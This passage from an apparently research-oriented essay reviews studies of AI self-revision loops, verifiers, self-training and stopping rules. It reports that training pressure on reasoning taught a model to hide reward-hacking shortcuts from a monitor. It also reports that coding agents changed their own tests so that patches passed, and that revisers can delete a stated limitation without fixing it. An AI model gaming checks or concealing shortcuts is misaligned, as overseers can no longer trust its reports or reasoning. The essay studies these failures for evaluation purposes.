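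Studies of software security find new errors too. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026), security got worse in 28.6% of GPT-4o's revision sequences even when the prompts asked for more secure code. Revisions sometimes removed the code that checks inputs. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) reports that models often fixed obvious vulnerabilities while adding "new, more subtle" ones over ten rounds. A model might miss such flaws when it checks its own work, though a flaw that seems subtle to a researcher isn't necessarily hard for the model to find when asked to look for it.

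In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), three rounds of revision raised the average share of secure programs across five models from 70.7% to 79.4%. Most of the gain came in the first one or two rounds, and later rounds occasionally undid earlier repairs.

Samanta and colleagues' loop comes closest to meeting both conditions. Among the runs that ended with the model's critic finding no errors, 2.5% of the correct first answers had become wrong. These new errors passed only one check, though, and the critic passes about a third of all wrong answers, so some may be visible errors that it missed by chance.

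Most of the wrong answers that loop approves were wrong from the start. Of the wrong first answers that ended in a clean verdict, 93.6% were still wrong. If 60 of every 100 first answers in those runs were correct, the loop would approve 1.5 answers that revision had spoiled and about 37 that had never been right. Some of those 37 may have changed from one wrong answer to another, as 23 of Gemini's did in Tanveer's test. Such a change could replace an error the critic detects with one it misses, without affecting the accuracy figures. Measuring this would require running the critic several times on the draft before and after each failed repair.

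## What happens when self-approved work is used for training?

In a revision loop, a false acceptance spoils one piece of work, but if a developer trains a model on work the critic passed, the same mistake can spoil many later answers. The developer might use each accepted draft as an example for the model to imitate, or use the critic's verdict as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes similar answers more likely. Suppose a model solves a price problem by treating a 20% rise followed by a 20% fall as cancelling out, and the critic passes the solution. Training on that solution makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake with wages, populations and exam scores.

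### Training on corrected rejects or on accepted answers

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* examines this risk in a cascade, a system that saves money by giving every question to a cheap "student" model first. A verifier checks the student's answer and either sends it to the user or rejects it, in which case a stronger "teacher" model writes a replacement. The developer can then train the student with a corrective loop, which uses only the teacher's answers, or a self-training loop, which also uses the student's accepted answers.

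In the earlier example of 100 drafts, the critic rejects 27 of the 30 drafts with visible errors but only one of the 10 with hidden errors. A corrective loop would therefore train on almost no corrections of hidden errors. A self-training loop would add the 69 accepted drafts to the training data. Twelve of those drafts are wrong, 9 of them with hidden errors, so training on them would teach the model to make those errors.

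To see where a corrective loop ends up, let *D* be the share of answers with an error the verifier catches and *B* the share with an error it misses. Training gradually reduces *D* to zero. Some of that improvement may carry over to *B*, since a model that gets better at algebra will probably make fewer algebra mistakes of every kind. If *g* is the amount by which *B* falls for each point removed from *D*, then *B* ends at

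*B*₀ − *gD*₀

where the zeros mark the starting values. In the example, *B*₀ is 12% and *D*₀ is 28%. If nothing carries over, 12% of the delivered answers stay wrong however long the training lasts. If *g* is 0.2, the figure falls to 6.4%. Self-training pushes *B* the other way, because each round also reinforces some of the missed errors.

The study tested this reasoning in a simulation where a simple classifier served as the student and the verifier approved everything in one region of the problem space. The teacher's answers were always correct. The table shows percentage error rates after eight rounds, averaged over 20 runs.

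| | Student's own answers | Delivered answers | Delivered answers, as measured by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 43.8 | 33.4 | 4.8 |
| Corrected rejects only | 30.4 | 24.9 | 4.6 |
| Corrected rejects and accepted answers | 35.6 | 29.6 | 4.5 |
| Corrected rejects, perfect verifier | 28.3 | 0 | 0 |

The student did about five points worse when trained on accepted answers than when trained on rejects alone, though still better than with no training. The lack of corrections for hidden errors did much less harm. With the flawed verifier, the student trained on rejects ended only two points behind one trained with a perfect verifier, because most of the improvement carried over. Error in the delivered answers stayed high mainly because the verifier kept accepting wrong ones.

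The study acknowledges that an error floor follows almost directly from how its simulation works. The sizes it reports may not carry over to language models. Checking a random 40% of answers against the truth, and training on the errors this exposed, lowered the delivered error only from 25% to 22%. Most of the checked answers were ones the verifier could already judge.

### When one model writes and checks its own training data

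Training on accepted answers can also work well. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) had one model write answers, judge them and learn from its verdicts. They used knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out which from their statements.

The model wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. In the usual setting, an answer counted as right if at least 60% of the verdicts approved it and as wrong if at least 60% rejected it. The researchers discarded the rest, then trained the model to prefer the approved answers over the rejected ones. In a second version of the experiment, the model revised its answers using its own feedback for up to four rounds, and the researchers took training pairs from cases where it rejected one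 draft and approved the next.

The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. The models trained on puzzles with two or three people, and the test included puzzles with up to eight.

| | Before training | Trained on own verdicts | Trained on own verdicts, with revision | Trained with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
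| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

The largest model did almost as well when trained on its own verdicts as when trained with the answer key. The second column shows the best of four approval thresholds, so its figures are somewhat optimistic. The other three thresholds made the 1B model worse. The 4B model reached 44.8% after a second round of training on harder puzzles, but it reached 53.3% when the same two rounds used an answer key.

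The 4B model improved even though it was a poor judge at the start. On 50 right and 50 wrong answers, it approved 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones. If we randomly pair an approved answer with a rejected one, the approved answer is right and the rejected one wrong about 30% of the time, and the reverse is true about 20% of the time. In the other half of the pairs, both answers are right or both are wrong. The pairs therefore include about three useful comparisons for every two harmful ones, which may be enough for training to help on average.

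The model's judgment improved too. After one round of training, it approved 31 of the 50 right answers and only 9 of the 50 wrong ones. This is good evidence that training on self-approved work doesn't have to make a critic more lenient. However, the test used puzzles from the training set, and it doesn't show whether the model could detect the errors it still made after training.

In a sample of 100 training puzzles, one round of revision by the 4B model corrected 27 of 41 wrong answers and spoiled 12 of 59 right ones. The 1B model spoiled nearly as many answers as it corrected, which helps explain why revision didn't improve its training data.

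The training mostly made the 4B model give right answers more often on puzzles it could already sometimes solve. After three rounds, its chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt had risen from 31.0% to 44.1%, but its chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 32 attempts had risen only from 78.0% to 78.8%. A loop like this is unlikely to help with a question on which the model almost always gives the same wrong answer and approves it.

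The gains were much smaller when the 4B model trained on open-ended questions without an answer key. Its score on the MATH-500 competition problems rose from 75.8% to 77.4%, and its score on grade-school mathematics fell slightly. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't reliably judge open-ended solutions. But in a small test with 60 questions from each set, its verdicts were 81% to 89% accurate on MATH and only 53% to 60% accurate on the puzzles. I think a better explanation is that the model had less room to improve. The gap between one attempt and 32 was 18 points on MATH-500, compared with 47 on the puzzles.

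### Measuring error through the verifier

The real-model experiments in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* show that a verifier's own figures can be a very poor measure of whether training on approved work is helping. The students were Qwen2.5 models and the verifiers were separate OpenAI models, so these results don't directly measure self-approval.

In the main experiment, a seven-billion-parameter student model answered grade-school problems, GPT-4o-mini checked the answers, and the student trained on corrected versions of the answers GPT-4o-mini rejected. The researchers estimated the error rate by having GPT-4o-mini check the delivered answers a second time, and the share it rejected stayed near 3%. The true error rate, measured against an answer key, ranged from 14% to 32%. Without training, the true rate stayed around 13%, so training made the system worse while GPT-4o-mini's estimate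 barely changed.

The student's decline can't have come from training on its own approved mistakes, because it trained only on the teacher's corrections. The study attributes the decline to training on the hardest questions in an unfamiliar style, which eventually broke the format of the student's answers. The same thing happened with teachers from OpenAI and from the student's own model family. Each experiment used a single random seed, so the round-to-round results could differ in another run. Because no training run improved a student, the predicted error floor never appeared in the experiments on real models.

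The verifier's false acceptance rate rose with the student's ability, from 12% for the smallest student to 55% for the one with 14 billion parameters, and then levelled off. The study attributes the rise to stronger models making subtler errors, a pattern Zhou and colleagues also found. Unlike them, it didn't control for the difficulty of the problems each student got wrong.

There is also some reason to doubt the automatic marking. The largest student, with 32 billion parameters, gave 67 wrong answers in a study that used 300 problems per condition, which implies an error rate of 22%. Qi and colleagues measured an error rate below 10% on the same benchmark for the much smaller version with seven billion parameters. Some of the 67 answers may therefore have been correct but in a form the marking didn't recognise, in which case the verifier was right to pass them. This would exaggerate both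 the false acceptance rates and the gap between 3% and 32%. Such marking errors would be especially likely for a student whose answer format had broken.

On harder competition problems, replacing the GPT-4o-mini verifier with the stronger GPT-4.1 cut the false acceptance rate from 42% to about 5%. GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the answers, though only 39% were wrong, and the stronger teacher had to answer every rejected question. According to the study, this cancels the savings the cascade was meant to provide. However, those figures imply that GPT-4.1 rejected only about 15% of the correct answers and that about four in five of its rejections were justified, so most of the extra cost went on replacing wrong answers.

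If a revision loop estimates its own error rate, the estimate will be close to zero, because the loop stops only when the critic finds no errors in the draft. Comparing even a small random sample of the finished work with known answers would give a better estimate.

### Training the critic as well

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model to judge its own proofs more reliably before relying on its verdicts. The Chinese company DeepSeek built the system for mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to check. Before this training, the model tended to claim that its proofs were correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

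The first step was to train the verifier. Experts scored proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier had to list a proof's faults and then score it, and its reward rose as its score got closer to the expert's.

A verifier could still earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invented the faults it listed. Shao and colleagues therefore used experts' ratings of the verifier's criticisms to train a "meta-verifier", which checks whether each reported fault is real and justifies the score. Adding the meta-verifier's rating to the reward raised the average quality of the criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96 without changing the accuracy of the scores. These quality ratings may be too favourable, because they came from the same meta-verifier that the verifier had been trained to satisfy. The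 meta-verifier is aimed at invented faults and does much less about faults the verifier misses.

Next, they trained the writer to produce a proof followed by an assessment of it. If *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ the writer's own score and *m* the meta-verifier's rating of the writer's assessment, the reward for a properly formatted answer is

0.76*s* + 0.24(1 − |*s*′ − *s*|)*m*

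The writer gets no reward if it gives a perfect score to a proof that the verifier scores 0. If it instead marks the proof as failing and correctly explains why, it can get 0.24. A proof that the verifier scores 1 can earn the full reward of 1 if the writer also marks it as correct. The reward therefore encourages the writer to report errors that the verifier can detect. But if the verifier misses an error, the writer can earn the full reward for a wrong proof that it marks as correct.

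As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. To score each new proof, the team ran the verifier on it many times and used several meta-verifier checks to confirm any faults the verifier reported. A proof with enough confirmed faults received the lowest score those faults supported, and a proof in which no check confirmed a fault received a 1. The team sent any other proof to an expert or left it out. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human scoring entirely.

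An error that every check misses would still enter the training data, as part of a proof marked correct. The paper reports that the automatic scores agreed well with experts' judgments, but it gives no figures.

For the hardest problems, the finished model ran a search that resembles a revision loop with a very strict stopping rule. The same model wrote 64 proofs of each problem and checked each proof 64 times. It then repeatedly revised the best proofs using the criticisms from its checks, stopping after 16 rounds or when one proof passed all 64 checks.

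Experts then graded the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from China's 2024 olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. The proofs for all 20 problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks. On the others, it usually identified real faults in its own work.

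This is some of the best evidence that a model can learn to judge its own proofs well. It doesn't show that a model can learn this from its own approval alone, because the training began with experts' scores for both proofs and criticisms. The two 2024 contests also took place well before the model's release, so its training data may have included some of their solutions.

### Training pressure that hid shortcuts

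Training against a check can also teach a model to keep evidence out of what the check examines. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). To estimate the effect of training on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model.

During training, the model's use of terms related to shortcuts (reward hacking) fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

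If those signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The 61% fall therefore probably reflects less explicit discussion as well as more unmentioned shortcuts. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model mentioned shortcuts about equally often throughout. This is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning made the model less open, but it doesn't show that the pressure caused the extra shortcuts.

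A revision loop also puts pressure on whatever the critic can detect. But revision normally changes one draft, while training changes the model and so affects its later answers. Google's run also put pressure on the model's reasoning, whereas a critic usually flags an error in the draft to be fixed.

Fixing a flaw and hiding it look most alike when the critic objects to a limitation that the draft itself states. If a proof states that one step assumes a function is continuous, the critic may object that this hasn't been shown. The reviser can prove that the function is continuous, or it can delete the sentence and leave the assumption in place. The critic might find no errors after either change, and training on accepted drafts would then reward both.

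## Can an outside check decide when to stop?

An outside check provides evidence of correctness that doesn't depend on the writer model's judgment. The best kind is a sound verifier. GPT-4 solved more problems of all four kinds when Stechly and colleagues let one decide when to stop. But few real tasks have a sound verifier for everything the user wants. Tests cover only some inputs and a proof checker covers only the proof, so a loop that stops when either passes can still deliver errors that the check doesn't cover.

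### Running tests

A test shows what the code does, which the writer can only predict by reading it. A loop can stop when every test passes, and running the tests usually requires little beyond computing time. But a pass is no evidence about behaviour that the tests don't cover.

*Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. A wrong fix changed the `escape` function, which makes text safe to display on a page, but left out a necessary change to the code that turns web addresses into links. The fix passed every existing test because the tests checked only the output of `escape`.

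Such gaps are common even in professional developers' tests. In SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, a proposed fix (a "patch") succeeds if it passes a selection of the project's tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of how well passing tests shows that code is correct. In one, researchers ran all the developers' available tests on 877 patches that had already passed, and 68 failed (8%). Another study, *SWE-ABS* (2026), used stronger tests, which rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (20%). The rate can be higher where the original tests are weak. *UTBoost* (2025) took 23 tasks with inadequate tests and found that 170 of the 599 patches that had passed them were wrong (28%).

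Stricter tests can also reject correct code. According to Wu and colleagues, the SWE-ABS team had to revise or remove its new tests for 53 of 500 tasks because those tests depended on details of the developers' own fixes. If a loop stops only when such a test passes, it will keep revising correct code until the code copies an irrelevant detail.

### Tests the model writes for itself

A new task often has no tests, so the model writes its own. Suppose a shop wants a discount on orders of "over 10 items", and the model takes this to include orders of exactly 10. It may write code that discounts those orders and a test that checks for the discount. The test will pass because it and the code are based on the same misreading.

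Model-written tests expose fewer faults when the model has already seen the faulty code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five models and measured how often model-written tests exposed the faults. Tests written after the faulty code exposed about 14%, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help. The researchers chose faults that were hard to expose, so both figures are lower than they would be for ordinary bugs. A revision loop can easily have the tests written before the code.

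In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) tested a loop that stops when the code passes the model's own test. For each of 449 bug reports, a model wrote a patch and a test. If the patch failed the test, the model could revise either one for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then ran the benchmark's hidden tests.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
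| Patches that passed the model's test at first | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 50 (22%) | 58 (33%) |
| Patches that passed only after revision | 22 | 22 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 14 (64%) | 13 (59%) |

A pass after revision was much weaker evidence that the code was correct than a pass at the first attempt, much as Rao and colleagues found with proofs that passed only after several rejections. Harder tasks probably explain some of the difference, but the loop can also fit the code to the test. In one case, Django was supposed to display a value with JSON's double quotes instead of Python's single quotes, and the model's test checked only the example in the bug report. The revised code passed, but it showed an "empty" placeholder for values that JSON can't represent, where the hidden tests required the value itself. In 4 of Claude's 22 cases, the code passed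 at least partly because the model changed the test.

Even when Ahmed and colleagues gave the loop the hidden tests for the bug, 6% of Claude's passing patches and 11% of GPT-4o's broke something that had worked before. A loop should therefore run the project's existing tests as well as any new ones.

Tests are much more useful when their expected results come from a source other than the model. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, had the same model write tests from two prompts, without seeing the code. One prompt briefly described the task and told the model to cover edge cases. The other added a list of rules the code had to follow. With the rules, the loop produced correct code 38 percentage points more often. Tests based on the rules never rejected correct code, while the others rejected 33% of it. Without the rules, doubling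 the number of tests barely helped.

The 18 tasks were small, and requirements were deliberately left out of their short descriptions, which gave the written rules a large advantage. On algorithmic problems with complete descriptions, the rules made no difference. The result supports writing down what the code should do before the loop starts, at least when a short request leaves that unclear.

### Proof checkers such as Lean

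A proof checker can expose gaps in a proof that both the writer and the critic accepted. Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, describe how Rethlas, which Liu compared to a mathematician and a referee, solved an algebra problem posed in 2014. Rethlas stopped revising when a verifier using the same model as the writer accepted the proof. A second agent, Archon, then had to fill non-trivial gaps while translating the proof into the language of the proof checker Lean.

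Once Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal statement is proved. Ju and colleagues point out that someone must still check whether this statement and its definitions express the intended question.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how small the difference between a correct and an incorrect translation can be. A standard theorem states that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set attains its maximum, so there is one point *x* where the function is at least as large as at every other point *y*. If a translator reverses the order of the quantifiers, the statement becomes "for every *y* there is an *x* where the function is at least as large as at *y*". This is trivially true, because *x* can be *y* itself. Lean accepts both as valid statements, and a loop that tried to prove the reversed one would finish almost immediately.

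Mistakes in translation are common. *Turing Agent* reports that its system translated 143 theorems from computer science papers into Lean, once with each of two models. Lean accepted 97.2% and 99.3% of the statements, but only 57.3% and 61.5% also kept the original meaning, according to a separate model. So about two in five of the statements that Lean accepted probably had a different meaning from the original theorem. The system reviews the meaning of its own translations before it releases them, which suggests that many of these errors had already passed that review.

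In one of the same paper's main examples, the theorem that the system proved does not match the problem. The problem is to find a fixed set of matrices that can detect every nonzero formula up to a given size, in number systems of positive characteristic, where adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. The theorem is about characteristic zero, where this never happens, as with ordinary fractions. The paper explains the difference, but someone who saw only the problem's title and that Lean had accepted the proof would wrongly conclude that Lean had verified the original result.

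Revising until Lean accepts a statement can hide an error. *LeanSide* (2026) translated the steps of students' proofs into Lean, and experts judged the translation unfaithful for 22 of 117 incorrect steps, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones. In 12 cases, the Lean version wouldn't compile because of a small slip by the student, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. The model had been told to preserve the student's mistakes, but the loop kept revising until the Lean version compiled, which corrected the slip. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls this "silent correction".

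Translation can also make a problem impossible to prove. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 such problems in a widely used benchmark, caused by errors such as missing brackets. A loop working on one of these would run until it reached its cap, however good the model was at mathematics.

The main drawback of a proof checker is the work of translating the proof into a form it can check. One of Turing Agent's proofs, about random logic puzzles, needed 108 auxiliary results. But a person who trusts Lean has to read only the main statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof. It also helps to settle the statement before the proof begins, as Turing Agent does, because the loop then can't pass the check by proving something easier.

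### Search engines and other tools

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early revision loop with access to tools. The model wrote an answer, checked it with a tool, criticised it using the result and then revised it. The loop returned the answer when the criticism indicated it was correct, or after a fixed number of rounds. In the tests on factual questions, it also stopped if the answer stayed the same through two corrections.

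The tool was Google for factual questions and a program interpreter for mathematics. The table shows the percentage of ChatGPT's answers that were correct. In the last column, ChatGPT revised only the answers that an answer key marked wrong.

| | First answer | Loop without the tool | Loop with the tool | With the tool and an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (facts) | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 | 69.6 |
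| TriviaQA (facts) | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 80.9 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 | 44.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 83.9 |
| SVAMP (mathematics) | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 89.0 |
| TabMWP (mathematics) | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 94.0 |

Search produced most of the gain on factual questions, while the interpreter added only one or two points in mathematics. A likely reason is that a search can supply a fact the model doesn't know, but a program with the wrong formula usually runs without an error message. The model still decided when to stop in both cases, and better decisions about which answers to revise would have added another 4 to 8 points (last column).

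Search can also be used more narrowly, to check citations. The verifiers in QED and Rethlas both look up each theorem that a proof cites. This catches invented citations with little effort, but it depends on the right source being in the index.

A more recent study measured how often a tool-assisted check caught errors in a commercial product. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, describes an AI business analyst made by the company Leni, which tested its own product. When the agent edits a spreadsheet, it can't see the results of its formulas, because the software it writes with doesn't calculate them. The loop therefore works as follows:

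1. Claude Opus 4.6 edits and saves the spreadsheet.
2. A separate program, LibreOffice, recalculates every formula.
3. The system reads the values back through a different code path from the one that wrote them.
4. A small model trained for this job compares the values with the task.
5. If it reports a problem, Claude makes a correction and the small model checks again. The loop runs at most twice.

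On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the full system scored 91.25%, compared with 80.25% for Claude alone. Better instructions and structure added 9.5 points, and the checking loop added only 1.5. The loop checked 397 spreadsheets, of which 40 were wrong. It caught 8 of those, repaired 6 and raised no false alarms.

The false acceptance rate was therefore 80%, even with an outside program doing the calculation. Of the spreadsheets that passed the check, 91.8% were correct, only slightly more than the 89.9% that were correct before it. Recalculation reveals a formula that gives an unexpected value, but not one that correctly calculates the wrong thing. Dastidar suggests that a conventional program in place of the small model would have caught many of the 32 missed errors. That is hard to assess because nobody had yet sorted them by cause.

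When Claude itself compared the values with the task, the loop fixed two spreadsheets instead of six. This result comes from a single run, and the study didn't test a large model from another company, so the small model's advantage could come from its training rather than its independence. Still, the result suggests that a model can overlook its own mistakes even when given the recalculated values.

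### A different model

A second model without tools of its own adds no new evidence about the world. It can help only because it has different knowledge and makes different mistakes, and leading models make many of the same mistakes. But it is easy to add to almost any loop and takes only one more model call. The loop can stop when the second model approves the work, or only when both models do.

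Lu and colleagues found that for the strongest reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the verifier gain was smallest on the models' own answers, larger on answers from the same family (such as another size of Qwen3), and largest on answers from other families.

They also measured how the verifier gain depends on the similarity between writer and verifier, using 24 pairings of models from the same family and 108 from different families. Their main measure of similarity compared numerical representations of the two models' solutions. A second used the probability the verifier assigned to each token of the writer's text. According to the line they fitted to the cross-family pairings, a verifier that assigns each token a 25% higher probability on average accepts about 10 percentage points more of the writer's wrong answers, and the gain is about 4 points lower. Within families, false acceptances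 also rose with similarity, but the gain hardly changed.

Cross-family checking helped more on tasks that the writers usually got right. A checker from another family may therefore help least on the hardest tasks, where a check is most needed.

### Human review

A person can judge whether the work answers the question they meant to ask, and an expert may know things that no model in the loop knows. Because experts' time is scarce, it makes sense to use the critic to choose which drafts a person reads and have the person decide when to stop. If the critic wrongly accepts a draft, the person wastes time reading it, but the loop doesn't end.

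Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give a formula for that cost. With *p*, *r* and *f* as before, the number of passing drafts an expert must read for each correct one is, on average,

1 + (1 − *p*)*f* / [*p*(1 − *r*)]

The average number of drafts an expert reads per correct one is one divided by the critic's precision, which is the share of passed drafts that are correct. If 5% of drafts are correct and the critic rejects 5% of those, the expert reads 13 drafts per correct one when the critic passes 60% of wrong drafts. That falls to 7 when the critic passes 30%. Correct solutions to hard research problems are rare, so Nie and colleagues first limit how many of them the critic may reject, then try to reject as many wrong ones as possible.

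The OSVerify method separates finding possible errors from judging them. One model call searches the whole proof for errors, and further calls search smaller and smaller parts. Other calls then judge each possible error 16 times, voting on whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The system rejects the proof if any one error gets enough "serious" votes.

The table shows the percentage of wrong proofs that passed when the system could reject at most 5% of correct ones. All three methods used the same fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b.

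| | Putnam100 (contest problems) | Hard2Verify (contest problems) | FirstProof-Eval (research problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 votes on the whole proof | 62 | 31 | 64 |
| OSVerify | 30 | 15 | 42 |
| OSVerify, with training to judge errors | 10 | 17 | 38 |

On average, OSVerify cut the number of wrong proofs that reached a person by 46%, or by 57% with training. On the research problems, if 5% of drafts were correct, an expert would read about 14 proofs to find each correct one with simple voting, and 8 to 10 with OSVerify. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the rejection threshold using the same proofs they tested it on.

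With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed, and experts confirmed them. The preprints' main conclusions held after corrections. OSVerify also found a mistake in a number theory paper that human review and 12 rounds of review by leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI had missed. These are selected successes, so they don't show how many errors OSVerify misses, but the number theory example shows that human reviewers can also approve a paper that contains a mistake.

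People also disagree about what is correct. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judging each one. All five agreed on only 118. In another study, reviewers examined 77 patches that behaved differently from the official fix and couldn't decide whether 51 of them were correct. A project's maintainers might have agreed more often, since they know what they want the software to do.

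### Which check suits which task?

| Kind of work | A reasonable point to stop | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | A reliable source states the answer | The source, or the model's reading of the question |
| Spreadsheets and calculations | Recalculated values match figures known in advance | Formulas for which there is no known figure |
| Code | The old tests pass, as do new ones based on written requirements | Behaviour that no test covers |
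| Mathematical proofs | Lean accepts a proof of a statement that an expert has read | The expert's reading of the statement |
| Essays and research judgments | A qualified reader accepts the work | Anything the reader overlooks or judges differently from others |

For the first four kinds of work, people can do most of their part before the loop starts, by writing the requirements or confirming the formal statement. The loop can then run many rounds without more help. For essays and research judgments, someone has to read the finished work and reread it after each substantial revision.

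Outside checks can verify parts of an essay. If an essay argues that a new policy reduced crime, a search can confirm the quotations and a program can rerun the statistics. Neither can determine whether the essay ignored a better explanation, such as a fall in crime that began before the policy. A second model might raise that objection, but someone would still have to judge whether the reply was good enough. The loop should report which claims it checked and how, because accurate figures can make an unchecked argument look more reliable than it is.

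## Can a loop stop well when no outside check exists?

Without an outside check, a loop can still avoid revising drafts that are probably right. Estimating how many errors its critic misses is much harder. Most methods need some drafts that someone has already marked right or wrong.

### Stopping when revision would do more harm than good

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, present a rule called VRR-Stop, which estimates the probability *b* that the current draft is correct. With *c* and *d* as the repair and damage rates, one more revision changes that probability by an expected

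(1 − *b*)*c* − *bd*

The loop revises while this is positive and stops when it isn't. It equals zero at *b* = *c*/(*c* + *d*), the level that accuracy approaches under constant revision.

To estimate *b*, the system asks the critic for eight verdicts on each draft. Let *p* be the probability that the draft was correct before the verdicts, and *k* the number of clean ones. With *f* and *r* as the false acceptance and false rejection rates, Bayes' rule gives

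*b* = *p*(1 − *r*)^*k* *r*^(8 − *k*) / [*p*(1 − *r*)^*k* *r*^(8 − *k*) + (1 − *p*)*f*^*k* (1 − *f*)^(8 − *k*)]

The formula treats the eight verdicts as independent, which repeated verdicts from one model usually aren't.

In one of the paper's cases, the small open model Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered a billing problem with 75 dollars, and four of its eight verdicts on that answer were clean. In this setting, 70% of first drafts were correct, *f* was 36.4%, *r* was 17.7%, *c* was 32.0% and *d* was 78.6%. The turning point is therefore 28.9%. These rates give the following results for a first draft:

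| Clean verdicts out of eight | Probability that the draft is correct | Expected change from one revision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | +27 points |
| 4 | 27% | +2 points |
| 5 | 75% | −51 points |

With four clean verdicts, the rule narrowly favours revision. In the paper's case, the revision changed the answer to 40 dollars, which was wrong, and six of the eight new verdicts were clean. Those six verdicts raise the revised draft's chance of being correct from 29% to 81%, so the rule would stop on the wrong answer.

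### What the 60.6-point advantage measures

In the main experiment, on 500 grade-school problems from GSM8K, 72.2% of the final answers were correct with VRR-Stop, compared with 11.6% after five forced rounds of revision.

But Wu and colleagues had deliberately corrupted the problem text given to the reviser. In the billing problem, the reviser's copy had "every 17 minutes" instead of "every 10 minutes", while the critic received the original, so any rule that seldom allowed revision would have done well. Leaving every first draft alone gave 70.0%, and the 2.2-point difference from VRR-Stop could be due to chance.

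The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the five GSM8K settings. The last column gives the results for VRR-Guard, a fallback rule that doesn't use estimated rates.

| Model and reviser's input | No revision | Five forced rounds | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, correct problem text | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, corrupted text | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
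| Qwen2.5-7B, corrupted text | 87.5 | 7.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Mistral 7B, corrupted text | 50.7 | 4.7 | 46.3 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, corrupted text | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |

VRR-Stop beat both simple policies in only one of these settings. It could still help someone who doesn't know which policy suits a new task. However, it estimates the repair and damage rates from up to 300 labelled pairs of drafts from before and after a revision. Those pairs would also show directly whether revision helps on average.

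VRR-Stop estimates the critic's error rates without labels. It counts the clean verdicts each draft receives, sorts the drafts into two groups, and assumes that the group with more clean verdicts is correct. The method underestimated the false acceptance rate by 16 to 31 percentage points in all eight configurations that used Qwen models. A likely reason is that some wrong drafts pass every time, so the method counts them as correct. In one set of 300 drafts, wrong drafts passed 49% of the time, but the method estimated 23%.

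In the main experiment, the underestimate was 19 points. If the other rates were right, this error alone would raise the probability for a draft with four clean verdicts from 27% to 71%, and the loop would stop. VRR-Stop did slightly better than a version given the true rates, which scored 69.4%. Overconfidence probably helped because it led to fewer revisions in a setting where revision usually did harm.

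Llama 3 8B, as a critic, passed 39% of correct drafts and 36% of wrong ones, so its verdicts gave almost no information about whether a draft was correct. The method estimated the critic's false rejection rate at 8%, but the true rate was 61%. The loop therefore treated rejections as strong evidence of error and kept revising correct drafts. Collecting more verdicts didn't solve the problem, since the estimate from 300 drafts was less accurate than an earlier one from 120.

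Repair rates also change during a run. With the correct problem text, Qwen2.5-3B's first revision repaired 41.5% of wrong drafts, but its fifth repaired only 3.2%, presumably because the early rounds had fixed the easy errors. A rule that relies on first-round rates will overestimate how many drafts later revisions repair.

### Replacing a draft only on a clear margin

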